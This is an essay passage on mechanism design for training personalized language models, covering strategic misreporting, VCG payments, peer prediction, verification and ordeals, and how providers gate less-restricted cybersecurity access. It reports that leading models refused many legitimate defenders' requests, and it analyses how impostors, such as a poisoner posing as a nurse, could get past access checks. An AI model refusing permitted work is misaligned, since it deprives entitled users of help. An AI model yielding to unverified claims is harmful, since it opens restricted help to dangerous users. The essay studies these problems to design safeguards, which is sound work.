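Ignoring the strength of preferences can lower average utility. In the earlier group, where 70% slightly dislike jokes and 30% love them, a randomly drawn labeler would usually choose the solemn model, and average utility would be −0.09 instead of 0.23. *Algorithmic Impact* proves that the loss from any such lottery can be arbitrarily large as a fraction of the best result. This is worse than the earlier factor of k because the paper measures utility relative to a model that chooses at random, so people's utility can be negative.

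The paper uses people's choices about kidney allocation, food donations, trolley problems and language models' replies to test how often this happens. In all four, the strategyproof lottery lost only a limited part of the best possible average utility. In the data on replies, which came from 2,387 annotators, the lottery left some people worse off than a model choosing at random would have, but so did ordinary RLHF and the policy with the highest average utility.

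### Why none of this counts against the single user

With one labeler, k is 1 and the worst-case loss of (k − 1)/k is zero. The median is that person's own weight, and Kleine Buening and colleagues find that their bound on lost utility reduces to the standard one for RLHF. Dictatorship is a bad way to run a shared model, but a personal model serves only the dictator. Gibbard and Satterthwaite's dictator chooses only among options that the rule allows to win, so the provider can still exclude restricted behavior from those options.

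Their algorithm still isn't perfectly strategyproof for one person. If a lone user's weight on humor is 0.3 and the uncertainty is 0.8, the algorithm sets humor to 0, but the user could raise the setting to 1 by claiming a weight of 3. The learner's caution works like the penalty for departing from the reference model, and it gives users the same reason to exaggerate their preferences.

### Shared parts of personal models

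When users' personal models share parts, such as the features or clusters in Park and colleagues' methods, one user's report also changes other users' models, so the conflict between users returns.

How much one user's report changes other users' models depends on how many people supplied evidence about the shared part. If only four of a provider's 10,000 users rate answers about falconry, each has about a quarter of the influence over what the shared features capture about it. Each report also has more influence in a small cluster. Suppose a cluster's humor level is the mean of its members' reports, on a scale from 0 to 1, and a user with a taste of 0.8 joins people who average 0.4. In a cluster of 20, reporting 1 instead of 0.8 moves everyone's model from 0.42 to 0.43. In a cluster of four, the same misreport moves it from 0.50 to 0.55, further from what the other three want.

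Shared features also let users influence what anyone's model can express. Suppose a learner has room for one more shared feature and chooses the one that explains the most variation among users, measured by the sum of their squared weights. Forty users care about formality and 30 about puns, all with a weight of 1. If everyone reports honestly, formality totals 40 and puns 30, so the learner adds formality. But squaring the weights makes exaggeration especially powerful. If one pun lover answers as though their weight were 3.4, the total for puns rises to 40.6 and the learner adds puns instead. The 40 users who wanted formal replies then can't get them, whatever they report.

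The provider could instead give each user one vote. Formality would then win the place by 40 to 30 and nobody would have a reason to lie, but this works only with two candidates. Suppose 35 more users want metaphors, which are also the pun lovers' second choice. If everyone votes honestly, formality wins with 40 votes, but if the pun lovers vote for metaphors, metaphors win with 65. Once there are three candidates that users can rank in any order, the theorem applies to the shared part, even though every user has a personal model.

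A provider can avoid most of this by freezing the shared parts before it collects personal reports, as the *Aplaud* method does with its shared adjustments. One user's reports then can't affect anyone else, and the single-user analysis applies again. But the shared parts have to be trained on somebody's data, and retraining them later on users' own reports would bring the problem back. The provider could instead train them on reports from people who won't use the product and so care less about the result, but the learned features might suit those people better than the users. Paying reporters could also change their incentive to lie.

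Two problems remain even if the shared part is strategyproof. First, strategyproofness covers one person changing one set of reports, but not friends who coordinate or one person with several accounts. Anyone who controls five of the nine accounts in a cluster controls its median. Second, honest reports can do harm. If many users sincerely give refusals low ratings, training the shared weights on those ratings can weaken refusals in the models of people who never objected to them. A provider that tests only what each user can obtain through their own reports would miss this, so it has to check every finished model against its limits, including the models of users whose own feedback was harmless.

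## Payments, weights and comparison with other reporters

The Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem covers rules that can only choose an outcome. A provider that can also charge people can discourage lying by making a misreport cost them more than they gain from it. It could also give more influence to people whose past reports proved accurate, or check each person's answers against other people's. Researchers developed these remedies for groups of reporters, and they are much less effective when one user trains a personal model.

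### Charging people for the loss they cause

The best-known payment rule is the Vickrey–Clarke–Groves (VCG) mechanism, which extends the second-price auction to any choice among outcomes. Each person reports what every outcome is worth to them in money, and the provider picks the outcome x with the highest total. Person i then pays

pᵢ = (the others' total value if the provider had ignored i) − (the others' total value from x).

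This is the loss that i's report imposes on everyone else. Subtracting it from what x is truly worth to i leaves

(i's true value for x + the others' total value from x) − (the others' total value if the provider had ignored i).

Person i's report can't change the last term. The part before it is the total value of x, which the provider maximizes if i is honest. So i can't do better by lying, whatever the others report. In the auction with bids of 2, 6, 4 and 1, the winner pays 4 because the others would have had an item worth 4 without her and get nothing with her.

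VCG payments also deter the earlier lie about humor and detail. The first labeler cared only about humor and, by pretending to dislike detail, got an answer worth 0.75 to her instead of 0.5. Her lie reduced the answer's value to the second labeler by 0.5, so she would pay 0.5 and end up with 0.25. If she is honest, she doesn't change the result, pays nothing and ends up with 0.5. The labeler who claimed a huge preference for emoji would pay almost 9 for a gain of 0.01.

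The rule has weaknesses. Two friends who want the same outcome can each claim a value high enough to make it win without the other's report. Removing either report would then leave the result the same, so neither friend pays. The rule also measures everything in money, so people who can afford to pay more have more influence.

### Payments for fine-tuning

Sun, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Mechanism Design for LLM Fine-tuning with Multiple Reward Models*, apply this idea to a provider that trains one model for several groups, such as hospitals with different specialties. Each group reports a reward model and its size, wᵢ. The provider then trains the model that maximizes

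sum of wᵢ × vᵢ(model) − D(model, initial model),

where vᵢ is the average reward that group i gives the model's answers, and D is a penalty for moving away from the initial model, such as β × KL.

The mechanism allows no negative rewards and rescales each group's rewards, for example so that the highest is 1. This stops groups from claiming enormous rewards but doesn't make them honest. A group that values its favorite answer at 1 and its least favorite at 0.6 can claim that its least favorite is worth 0, which makes the model less likely to give that answer. Sun and colleagues prove that, without payments, such a lie always helps a group that values every answer above zero and some answers more than others. They add that lying probably helps in most other cases.

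Their payment is the VCG charge with the penalty included. Let S₋ᵢ be the provider's objective without group i's term. Then

pᵢ = S₋ᵢ(model trained without group i) − S₋ᵢ(model trained with everyone).

With this payment, reporting both preferences and size honestly is a dominant strategy for each group, and no honest group pays more than the model is worth to it. When D is based on KL divergence, any other payment rule that keeps groups honest can differ from this one only by an amount that doesn't depend on the group's own report, so the provider has little room to design a lower charge. The method requires an objective that adds up the groups' values, so it doesn't work for MaxMin-RLHF, whose objective depends only on the worst-off labeler.

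In practice, the provider's reward models are imperfect. Sun and colleagues show that if the reward the provider uses for each answer is within ε of the reported one, a group can gain at most 2wᵢε by misreporting its preferences. For a group of five and an ε of 0.05, the limit is 0.5, while the model can be worth at most 5 to the group. If ε is 0.3, the limit is 3, which offers little protection. A provider that fits reward models to a few dozen comparisons could easily make errors that large.

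Computing the exact payments takes one extra training run per group. The provider could avoid these runs by comparing only models saved during the main run, but a group's own report affects those models, so honesty is no longer guaranteed. Stopping each extra run early would keep groups honest, but the provider may sometimes have to pay them.

In their experiments, Sun and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-2 7B, a language model from Meta. In one task, one group wanted harmless answers and the other wanted funny ones. In the second task, one group cared about the quality of summaries and the other about their faithfulness. The group sizes were 3 and 7, 5 and 5, or 7 and 3. To save computation, the researchers trained one model on each reward and had the provider choose from a fixed set of blends of these models.

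The researchers had one group either overstate its size or subtract some of the other group's reward from its own. Both lies got the group a model it valued more, but the payments rose enough that honesty gave the highest utility in every case. The experiment had no human participants, and the proof already implies that honesty is best once the provider charges these payments, so the more informative finding is that simple lies benefit the group when there are no payments.

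The paper's appendix gives exact figures for a similar simulation, based on results that other researchers had published. Here, four people want helpfulness, five want harmlessness and three want humor, and the first group varies the size it claims:

| Size the first group claims | Value of the model to that group | Payment | Value minus payment | Total value to all groups |
|---|---|---|---|---|
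| 2 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 6.51 |
| 4 (the truth) | 1.05 | 0.62 | 0.43 | 6.94 |
| 8 | 3.54 | 5.37 | −1.83 | 4.68 |
| 12 | 4.00 | 6.51 | −2.51 | 4.00 |

If the group claims to have 12 members, it gets exactly the model it wants, and the other two groups get nothing of value. It then has to pay 6.51, the total value those groups would have had without it.

### Payments from comparisons and probabilities

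Most people can't say what a model is worth to them in dollars. *Eliciting Truthful Feedback for Preference-Based Learning via the VCG Mechanism* estimates these values from comparisons instead. Its main example is an electricity company that wants households to shift their heating or laundry to other times. Each household answers K questions about which of two schedules it prefers. The company estimates every household's costs with the Bradley–Terry model, then uses the estimates to compute the schedule and the VCG payments.

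With high probability, and ignoring logarithmic factors, a household can gain at most an amount proportional to d/√K by misreporting, where d is the number of features that determine its costs and K is the number of questions. Quadrupling the number of questions therefore halves the limit. The limit holds for any pattern of answers, including honest answers with a few labels flipped, a pattern that the definition of misreporting in Kleine Buening and colleagues excludes. But the theorem requires more than d(d+1)/2 questions for each person, which means at least 56 when there are ten features.

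The method also assumes that the company knows how consistently each person chooses. Suppose two people both value one schedule at $1 more than another. One picks it 73% of the time and the other, who pays closer attention, picks it 88% of the time. If the company treats both as equally consistent, it concludes that the schedule is worth $1 more to the first person and $2 more to the second, so it can set the wrong payments even when both answer honestly.

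In Park and colleagues' setup, each labeler divides 100% among the possible answers to show how much they like each one. A labeler's loss is the distance between their own percentages and the combined percentages, plus any charge. Park and colleagues design charges under which honest reports are optimal and the combined percentages maximize a measure of the group's welfare.

A simplified example, in which a labeler's loss is the squared distance between the rate they want and the rate the model uses, shows how they can gain by lying. Suppose three labelers want a model to answer casually 90%, 40% and 20% of the time, and the provider uses the average, 50%. The labeler who wants 90% has a loss of 0.4², or 0.16. If they claim to want 100%, the average rises to about 53% and their loss falls to 0.134.

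The VCG charge is the extra loss this labeler's report causes the other two. Without this labeler, the average would be 30%, and the other two would lose 0.02 between them. At 50% they lose 0.10, so the charge is 0.08 and the labeler's total loss, including the charge, is 0.24. Claiming 100% raises the charge to 0.109 and the total loss to 0.243. Lying no longer benefits the labeler, so the provider can keep using the average instead of switching to the median.

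### Weights that reward accuracy

A platform that can't pay people for every answer might reward them with influence instead. Hao and Duan (2026), in *Truthful Online Preference Aggregation for LLM Fine-Tuning in Mobile Crowdsourcing*, extend a method they first proposed in 2024. In their setting, a navigation company asks drivers whether a road is congested, and each driver reports a probability. The company uses a weighted average of these reports to fine-tune a language model. Later, it learns from road sensors who was right and updates the weights.

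A poorly chosen rule for updating weights can reward lying. Suppose the truth counts as 1 if there is congestion and 0 if there isn't, and a driver gets a weight of 1 if their report was within 0.2 of the truth, 0.5 if it was between 0.2 and 0.5 away, and 0 otherwise. A driver who thinks congestion is 60% likely can expect a weight of 0.3 if they report 60%, but 0.6 if they report 80%.

Hao and Duan instead use

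new weight = old weight × (1 − α × average squared error),

where α controls how quickly inaccurate people lose influence. Squared error rewards honesty here for the same reason as in the earlier scoring rule for weather forecasts. A common alternative, called Hedge, multiplies the weight by exp(−η × average squared error), where η plays a similar role to α. This treats large errors more leniently and so encourages gambling. With η at 1, someone who thinks congestion is 80% likely can expect to keep 87.4% of their weight by reporting 80%, and 88.1% by reporting 90%.

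Under this rule, the platform's total squared error over T rounds with N workers exceeds that of the best single worker by at most 3√(T × ln N / 2). With five workers, this bound is about 60 over 500 rounds, or 0.12 per round, and it falls to 0.012 per round over 50,000 rounds. In a simulation with five workers, the most accurate one had more than 90% of the total weight after 500 rounds. If the platform gets the truth wrong with probability ε when checking reports, a worker's best report is still within ε of their real belief.

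The proof assumes that workers want to maximize their own weight, but their influence depends on their share of the total. This can bring back a slight incentive to lie. Suppose two workers have equal weights, both believe congestion is 80% likely, and α is 0.5. If one reports 80%, the other can expect a 50% share by also reporting 80% and a 50.05% share by reporting 75%. The effect is tiny here and shrinks as α does.

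Hao and Duan tested the method by fine-tuning GPT-2, a small language model from 2019, to say whether a radio channel was busy. Over 20 rounds, the method did better than the alternatives they tried, including Hedge and the median. In this test the platform can look up the correct answer afterward, which it can't do for a preference such as a user's liking for jokes.

### Checking people against their peers

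When nobody can look up the truth, a provider can compare reporters with one another. The simplest approach is to reward reporters for agreeing with the majority, but then they will try to guess what the majority thinks. Hao and Duan prove that a standard statistical method, which estimates the truth and each reporter's reliability together, has this problem. If everyone else gives the same answer, a reporter can appear more reliable by giving it too, even if they disagree with it.

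Peer prediction is a more careful approach, which treats each report as a forecast of what another person will say. Suppose half of all summaries are accurate, and a careful reader judges each one correctly 80% of the time. An annotator who thinks a summary is accurate should expect a careful peer to agree with probability

0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 68%.

An annotator who thinks the summary is inaccurate should expect the peer to call it accurate only 32% of the time. The provider converts the annotator's answer into the matching forecast and scores it against the peer's answer, using the earlier quadratic rule. If the peer is honest, an honest annotator can expect a score of 0.78, and one who reports the opposite can expect 0.65. An annotator who doesn't read the summary can expect 0.72, so reading is worthwhile if the gain of 0.06 outweighs the effort. If the gain is too small, the provider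 can scale up all the payments.

The weakness is that annotators can score higher if they all ignore the summaries. If everyone always answers "accurate", every forecast of 68% is scored against a peer who agrees, and everyone scores 0.90. No one gains by being the only honest reader, so this is also an equilibrium, and everyone scores higher in it than in the honest one.

*Mechanism Design for Alignment via Human Feedback*, by Manyika, Wooldridge and Gan, studies this problem for the comparisons used in RLHF. In its model, annotators choose both how much effort to make and whether to report what they find. The paper defines three properties that a payment scheme should have. One is "Uninformed Equilibrium Incompatibility", which presumably rules out equilibria like the one above, and the others concern honesty and effort. The researchers also propose a scheme called Acyclic Peer Agreement,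 which they "hope to prove" has all three properties.

### Spotting careless users

Providers often catch careless annotators by including questions with known answers or by asking the same question twice. Cai and Li (2025), in *Users as Annotators*, point out that this is hard with ordinary users, who write their own prompts and won't label the same answers again. They suggest showing each user one reply from a strong model and one from a weaker one. Users who read both replies should usually choose the stronger model's, while those who click at random should choose it half the time.

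Let μ be the share of comparisons in which people in general prefer the stronger model's reply, and let η be a user's attentiveness, from 0 to 1. Cai and Li assume that the user picks the stronger model's reply with probability

1/2 + η × (μ − 1/2).

If μ is 0.74, a fully attentive user picks the stronger model in about 37 of 50 comparisons, and someone who clicks at random picks it in about 25. An algorithm estimates how attentive each user is, and the provider discards labels from the users with the lowest estimates.

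Cai and Li simulated 400 users with 50 comparisons each, using an existing reward model to choose the better reply whenever a user was paying attention. They then trained a version of Qwen2.5-7B on the labels and measured its win rate against the original model. Keeping only the 80% of users who seemed most attentive raised the win rate by 4, 6, 6 and 1 percentage points in the four main tests. Filtering had no effect on the win rate when both replies in a comparison came from the same model, because attentive and careless users then look alike.

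In the simulation, attentive users all agree about which reply is better, but real users don't. Suppose the stronger model writes longer replies and a careful user prefers short ones. If they choose the stronger model in only 15 of 50 comparisons, the method will classify them as inattentive and may discard their labels. This is a serious flaw for personalization, because it removes the people whose tastes differ most from the average.

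The method wasn't designed to catch strategic users, who can pass it quite easily. A user who wants more jokes can lie in the few comparisons that involve humor and choose the stronger model's reply everywhere else. Cai and Li suggest that a provider could also award points or badges for attentive feedback. That would give users a reason to guess which model wrote each reply, instead of choosing the reply they like.

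### One user and nobody to compare with

When a user trains only their own model and its outputs affect nobody else, the standard VCG payment is zero. This is fine if the learner gives the user the best available model, because honesty is already optimal. But if the learner has another aim or relies on a penalty, a zero payment does not remove the user's reasons to lie.

The formula from Sun and colleagues gives a different result because it counts the penalty as part of the "others'" welfare. Without the user, the provider would keep the initial model, where the penalty is zero. A lone user therefore pays an amount equal to the penalty, β × KL.

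This payment stops the earlier user from exaggerating their taste for terse replies, because they would then pay 3.20 for a model worth 1.61 to them. But if they report honestly, they pay 0.08 and still get terse replies only 7% of the time. Charging them makes sense if moving away from the reference model harms someone. If the penalty exists mainly to keep the user's own replies coherent, the provider would be charging them for a risk they already bear, and it would be better to let them choose the strength of the penalty.

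Weighting reporters by accuracy also has no effect when there is only one, because a weighted average of one report is that report, whatever its weight. The provider could treat the population average as a second reporter and give the user more weight if their early ratings predict their later ones. But a user who always exaggerates would then gain influence, because their early ratings would predict their later ones.

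Peer prediction fails for a deeper reason. Suppose everyone knows that 20% of users prefer terse replies. Then a user who likes terse replies and one who dislikes them both see a 20% chance that a random peer prefers them. If the provider bases payment on the peer's answer, both users expect the same amount for the same report, so the payment can't give one a reason to say "terse" and the other a reason to say "long".

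Sometimes a person's taste does affect what they expect of others. If people who like terse replies think that 30% of users agree with them, and everyone else thinks it is 20%, the quadratic rule penalizes each false report by 0.01. The earlier user who exaggerates by always picking the terse reply changes about six labels out of 50, so they would lose about 0.06 in payments but gain about 1,470 over 1,000 replies. Even if the two scales are only roughly comparable, the provider would have to make the payments enormous to deter this.

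### A price for restricted behavior

VCG payments become useful again if a user's model can harm other people. Suppose a restricted output causes expected harm of 30, measured in money. The provider can treat the people at risk as another participant, who loses 30 if the user gets this output and nothing otherwise. The user's VCG payment for the output is then 30. A user who values the output at 10 declines it, and one who values it at 40 buys it. Neither has a reason to lie, because the menu offers the ordinary model for free and the less restricted one for 30.

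Many economists recommend similar charges for carbon dioxide, because a ton of it does roughly the same damage whichever factory emits it. The harm from a language model's answer depends much more on who receives it. Suppose 999 toxicologists would each cause an expected harm of 1 by getting detailed answers about a poison, mostly through accidental leaks, and one poisoner would cause a harm of 10,000. A price equal to the average harm would be about 11. A toxicologist who values the answers at 10 would not buy them, although selling to her would do more good than harm, while the poisoner, who values them at 500, would.

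The price also changes who buys. If the toxicologists' values are spread evenly between 0 and 40, about 724 of them will pay 11, and the average harm per buyer rises to almost 15. Raising the price to match drives away more toxicologists and increases the average again. The provider would have to charge more than 500 to exclude the poisoner, but no toxicologist would pay more than 40.

Payments let a provider separate people who rank all the models in the same order, which a menu without prices can't do. But prices separate them by how much they will pay, which depends on their wealth and determination as well as their need. A hospital trainee may have a better reason to ask for a model than a rich hobbyist but be less able to pay.

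The provider would also have to estimate the harm, because the potential victims don't submit reports. It would have a financial reason to underestimate it, since it sells only to users who value the output above the price. Unless the provider passes the money on, the victims get no compensation. Pricing therefore suits limited harms that vary little between users, such as the extra load from very long answers on a shared service, but it is a poor way to control access to instructions for making a poison.

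### Where these methods work

The same methods are better suited to paid annotators. When an annotator checks whether a summary is faithful to its source, other people can check the same thing. The provider can give the same summary to several annotators and mix in some summaries that experts have already judged. The annotators may never use the finished model, so even a modest payment can matter more to them than influence over it. The main problem is then getting them to read carefully, which the payments can address directly.

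In Coyne's terms, these methods work best when labels apply the designers' standard or provide evidence about a shared fact. Some reports from ordinary users also do this. For example, if a provider asks users to flag answers that break its rules, it can have staff review a sample of the flags, then give more weight to users who apply the rules accurately.

Paid annotators could also supply the data for any shared features that a provider freezes before it collects personal reports. The provider could check the annotators' factual judgments against each other's, but if it excludes annotators for having unusual tastes, the features might fail to represent users who share those tastes.

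## Verification and costs that only some users can bear

A toxicologist and a poisoner who rank every model the same way will choose the same one from any menu of free models. To treat them differently without charging money, a provider has to ask for something that the poisoner can't do, or would find much harder than the toxicologist would. The toxicologist might, for example, show a professional license or pass an exam on material she already knows.

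In *Automated Mechanism Design for Classification with Partial Verification*, Zhang, Cheng and Conitzer (2021) study this problem for loans and university places, where every applicant wants the best category regardless of what they deserve. They call the task "hopeless" if anyone can report anything. But a person with large debts and no job can't easily pass for a wealthy one with a secure career. Economists use the term partial verification for cases like this, where each type of person can make some false claims but not others.

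### When the revelation principle fails

Green and Laffont (1986), in *Partially Verifiable Information and Mechanism Design*, worked out when the revelation principle still holds under partial verification. An example with three types shows how the principle can fail. Suppose novices, intermediates and experts in computer security all want a less restricted model, and the provider wants to give it to everyone except the novices. With a generous reference, a novice can pass for an intermediate and an intermediate for an expert, but a novice can't pass for an expert.

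If the provider accepts anyone who claims to be an intermediate or an expert, novices get in by claiming to be intermediates. If it accepts only people who claim to be experts, intermediates can exaggerate and get in, but novices can't. The provider then gets the result it wanted, but only because intermediates lie. No rule that keeps everyone honest could achieve this, because it would have to accept people who report being intermediates, and novices would then lie to get in.

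The usual proof, in which the organizer sends each person's best message for them, fails here. A novice who claimed to be an intermediate would benefit from an expert's reference that they could not have obtained themselves.

Green and Laffont's "nested range condition" rules this out. It requires that if one type can pass for a second, and the second can pass for a third, then the first can also pass for the third. The example would meet the condition if novices could also pass for experts, but then the provider couldn't keep novices out. It would also meet the condition if novices couldn't pass for intermediates, and then honest reporting would work.

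*Project selection with partially verifiable information* (2020) notes that evidence people can hide but not fabricate meets the condition. Someone with three certificates can pose as a person with any two of them, and can also pose as anyone that person could imitate by hiding one more. Bull and Watson (2002), in *Hard Evidence and Mechanism Design*, think such cases are common, because the condition holds whenever people can present any combination of the documents they have. Singh and Wittman (2001) suggest that the condition may be too restrictive.

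*Mechanism Design with Partially Verifiable Information* (Strausz, 2017) shows that the revelation principle always holds if the rule specifies both the outcome and the evidence a person must show for it. A user with intermediate experience can then report that level truthfully, and the provider grants them access if they produce the reference an expert would show. That reference still exaggerates their experience, even though their report is true.

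Designing the rule is also easier when the principle holds. Zhang and colleagues give a fast method for cases where everybody wants the same outcomes. It requires each user to get a model at least as good as that of anyone they can pass for. They also prove that finding the best rule is NP-hard when the principle fails, which means that no known method is fast on every large case.

The constraint can hurt honest users. Suppose a poisoner can get a student card but not a toxicologist's credentials. Detailed answers would be worth 3 to each of 200 students, but two poisoners with student cards would each do 1,000 worth of harm. The provider can't accept the students without accepting the poisoners, so it compares a benefit of 600 with a harm of 2,000 and refuses them all.

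But a provider doesn't need to check every claim. If a model is more restricted for children, for instance, few adults will gain by pretending to be children. *Partial Verification as a Substitute for Money* (2018) gives a method for identifying a "harmless" set of types, which helps a designer work out what verification has to achieve.

Sometimes people can't show all the evidence they have. Suppose an upload form accepts only one file. A hospital nurse has a staff badge, a shop pharmacist has a pharmacy license, and a hospital pharmacist has both. The provider wants to accept only hospital pharmacists, but no single file identifies them. Bull and Watson show that a staged process can help in such cases, with the user making a claim, the provider responding and the user then showing evidence. Here, the provider could toss a coin to decide which document to request. A hospital pharmacist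 could always produce it, while each of the other two would fail half the time.

### Random checks and penalties

Whether a chance of failing deters an impostor depends on what they lose by it. Suppose access is worth v to them and the ordinary model, which they get by being honest, is worth g. The provider checks each claim with probability q. An impostor who fails the check loses both models and pays a penalty F. Lying doesn't pay if

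(1 − q) × v − q × F ≤ g, or F ≥ (v − g) / q − v.

If access is worth 5, the smallest sufficient penalties are:

| Chance of a check | Penalty if the ordinary model is worth 0 | Penalty if it is worth 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 5 | 1 |
| 20% | 20 | 10 |
| 10% | 45 | 25 |
| 1% | 495 | 295 |

Rare checks therefore need enormous penalties, which a provider usually can't impose. It can close an account, but it can't normally fine a user. Meir, Wagner and Ben-Porat (2026), in *Truthful Reporting of Competence with Minimal Verification*, study how many people a designer must check when penalties have a limit. In their example, students grade their own home exams and the teacher can retest some of them in class. The required chance of a check is

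q = (claimed grade − guaranteed minimum grade) / (claimed grade + largest penalty).

They prove that no rule can give more accurate grades with fewer checks if honesty must stay optimal and truthful students must never lose by it. In our example, the ordinary model corresponds to the minimum grade. If the provider's only penalty is to take both models away, it has to check everyone when the ordinary model is worth nothing, 60% of applicants when it is worth 2, and 20% when it is worth 4. The provider can therefore check fewer people by improving the model that everybody gets.

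Checks can also penalize honest users. If a provider checks 1% of nurses and wrongly rejects 2% of the honest ones it checks, one honest nurse in 5,000 is penalized. That may be tolerable if the penalty is losing access until she can appeal, but not if she has to pay 495.

Some lies are also harder to catch than others. *Probabilistic Verification for Obviously Strategyproof Mechanisms* (2018) lets the chance of detection depend on both the true type and the claimed one. Suppose the provider checks half of all applicants, and a check exposes 90% of laypeople but only 30% of former nurses with expired licenses. If access is worth 5 and the ordinary model is worth 0, a penalty of about 6 deters the laypeople, but deterring the former nurses requires a penalty of about 28.

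The timing of the check also matters. Mylovanov and Zapechelnyuk (2017), in *Optimal Allocation with Ex-post Verification and Limited Penalties*, consider a designer who learns the truth only after awarding a prize and can then destroy a fraction c of its value to the winner. For example, a college might withdraw the rest of a scholarship from a student who performs badly. A liar who wins still keeps 1 − c of the prize's value, so to keep people honest, the designer must give even applicants who admit they are unqualified a chance of winning that is at least 1 − c times the best applicant's chance.

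If the designer can recover 80% of the value (c = 0.8), unqualified people need a chance at least a fifth as large as the best applicant's. The recoverable share may well be that high for months of access to a franker assistant. But it is close to zero for instructions that a user can copy in one conversation, because closing the account afterward takes back almost nothing. In that case, the provider has to check before it grants access.

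### Ordeals

A provider that can't verify a claim may still be able to make false claims more burdensome than true ones. *Targeting Transfers through Restrictions on Recipients* (Nichols and Zeckhauser, 1982) uses the word "ordeal" for a pure burden that people must bear to qualify for a benefit. Eyal and Herlitz give long waits, travel and form-filling for healthcare as examples.

In Nichols and Zeckhauser's example, a benefit is worth 100 to one person and 10 to another. An ordeal that imposes a burden of 11 on each of them deters the second person and leaves the first with a net benefit of 89. This works because the person who should get the benefit also values it more. A poisoner may want detailed answers far more than a toxicologist does, so the ordeal has to be more burdensome for the poisoner than for the toxicologist.

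Suppose passing an exam takes 1 unit of effort for a qualified applicant, who already knows the material, and 6 for an impostor, who has to learn it. If access is worth 5 units to each of them, she gains 4 by applying and he would lose 1, so only she applies. If access is worth 8, she gains 7 and he gains 2, so both apply and the exam no longer separates them.

The provider could double the length of the exam. It would then cost her 2 and him 12, so if access is worth 8, she would again take the exam and he would not. But an exam of any length costs him six times what it costs her, so if he values access more than six times as much as she does, any exam long enough to deter him will also deter her. A poisoner who values the answers at 500 would take an exam that cost him 480. The same exam would cost a toxicologist 80, which is more than most toxicologists would bear.

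In *Ordeal Mechanisms in Targeting*, Alatas, Banerjee and colleagues (2013) ran an experiment on ordeals in 400 Indonesian villages, using a cash program for very poor households. In half the villages, officials drew up a list of candidates, interviewed them at home and enrolled those who passed a test of their assets. In the other half, people had to travel to a registration site and wait to take the test.

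The money went to poorer households in the villages where people had to apply. Beneficiaries there consumed 21% less per person than those in the other villages, and the very poorest were twice as likely to receive the money. Yet only about 60% of the very poorest applied. Moving the application site an average of 1.7 kilometers farther away cut applications by about 17%, with rich and poor dropping out in similar proportions. The researchers' model suggests that only much longer waits, of nine hours or more, would noticeably improve the selection.

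Their explanation is that richer households expected to fail the asset test, so even a small effort wasn't worthwhile. The same could happen when people apply to a provider for access. Suppose applying lowers everyone's payoff by 1, access raises it by 5, and a check passes 95% of qualified people and 10% of impostors. A qualified applicant expects to gain 3.75 and an impostor to lose 0.5. A short form backed by a real check may therefore deter most casual impostors, while a longer form mainly adds to the burden on everyone else. The short form and check wouldn't deter the poisoner, whose 10% chance of access is worth 50 to him.

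Alatas and colleagues also point out that a requirement can hurt the wrong people. An hour of waiting costs a rich person more in lost earnings, but the smaller loss may hurt a poor person more. A rich person can also drive to a site that a poor person has to walk to. For software, the equivalent requirements are a paid subscription, a recent phone, good English and free time. Meeting them is weak evidence of whether someone will misuse a model.

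Some qualified people can't meet the requirement. A nurse who trained abroad may have no local license, and a self-taught security researcher may have no employer to vouch for them. If the provider checks only documents, it can't tell these people from impostors. The provider can offer another route, such as an interview or a reference from an approved user, but each new route gives impostors another way to apply.

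### How providers decide access now

OpenAI's cybersecurity program combines several of these methods. A model that can find weaknesses in software helps both the people who repair them and the people who exploit them, and both groups want the most capable version. OpenAI introduced Trusted Access for Cyber in February 2026 with automated identity checks for individuals, then added tiers for users willing to authenticate themselves as defenders. Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026) reports that many defenders had been facing high refusal rates from leading models, so the ordinary safeguards were already hindering qualified people.

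The program, now called Daybreak, has two tiers above ordinary use. OpenAI says Daybreak Blue reduces refusals on several general models for approved defensive work, such as reviewing code and analyzing malware. Daybreak Red adds specialized cyber models and covers authorized attempts to break into systems. Only organizations can apply for Red, although OpenAI has made exceptions for some individuals.

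Individuals who apply for Blue must be at least 18, have a paid plan, verify their identity and own a physical security key, a small device that proves they hold the account. Meeting these conditions doesn't guarantee approval, because OpenAI also considers the intended use, the risks and whether the applicant can strengthen cybersecurity more widely. A contract or purchase can't secure access either, so a determined attacker couldn't simply pay for it.

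Verifying identity makes it harder for someone who loses access to return under a new name, so losing access becomes a larger penalty. The key makes approved accounts harder to steal, but having one isn't evidence of the owner's profession. Both requirements also impose an ordeal on honest applicants, though probably a modest one for people who work in security.

GPT-6 Astra, one of OpenAI's most capable models, has tighter rules. Fortune (2026) reported that a small group of testers, including the US government and organizations that protect critical infrastructure, would get Astra's full cyber functions first. OpenAI didn't name the organizations. It planned to widen access through Daybreak Blue once it was confident in the model's calibration. For now, Blue users get Astra with its standard safeguards, and only Red users get fewer refusals.

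None of this shows what an approved user will do. OpenAI allows Daybreak only on systems that users own or have permission to test, but a person can pass every check and then break that rule. *Dynamic Mechanism and Information Design in AI-Agent Environments* (2026) proves a revelation principle for partial verification, but that principle concerns what people privately know, not whether anyone can observe what they do. A provider therefore also needs to monitor use after granting access.

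Under OpenAI's published rules, an unverified claim isn't enough to reduce refusals. A user without approval gets the standard safeguards, and even an approved user has to switch Daybreak on. If a sentence such as "I defend a hospital's network" were enough, attackers would soon learn to write it.

The same reasoning applies to claims in ordinary conversation. Suppose 990 honest users and 10 dangerous ones will all say they are nurses if that gets them an answer. Each honest user gains 1 unit of benefit from an answer. If each dangerous user does 20 units of harm, answering everyone produces a net benefit of 790, and the provider could drop the question about nursing. If each does 1,000 units of harm, the provider should refuse everyone who offers only that claim as evidence.

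Providers face a similar choice between documents and inference when they check a user's age. A provider that estimates age from how people write doesn't have to collect identity documents from everyone, but a teenager can imitate an adult, perhaps with little effort. An adult whom the system mistakes for a teenager may still have to produce a document.

### Facts, preferences and privacy

A license shows that a user is a nurse, and her choices between sample answers may show that she likes short ones, but neither kind of evidence can replace the other. A provider can use verified facts to set the menu of options and use her preferences only to choose from it. Each user then has no reason to misstate their tastes, as with any fixed menu.

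Users may still have a reason to hide facts. If proving another fact can only add models to a user's menu, the user loses nothing by proving it. But if a provider gives the adult menu to people of unknown age and a smaller menu to people who prove they are 16, a 16-year-old who wants the adult menu won't offer proof. To enforce the limit, the provider has to give the smaller menu to everyone who shows no evidence of age, including adults who would rather not identify themselves.

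This makes privacy a serious objection to verification. People ask assistants about illness, sex, debt and crime, and an identity check can attach a legal name to those questions. A leak could expose both, and some people may stop asking. Daybreak approval doesn't include Zero Data Retention, OpenAI's separate arrangement for limiting the data it keeps, so OpenAI may still store the work of a defender who passes the identity check.

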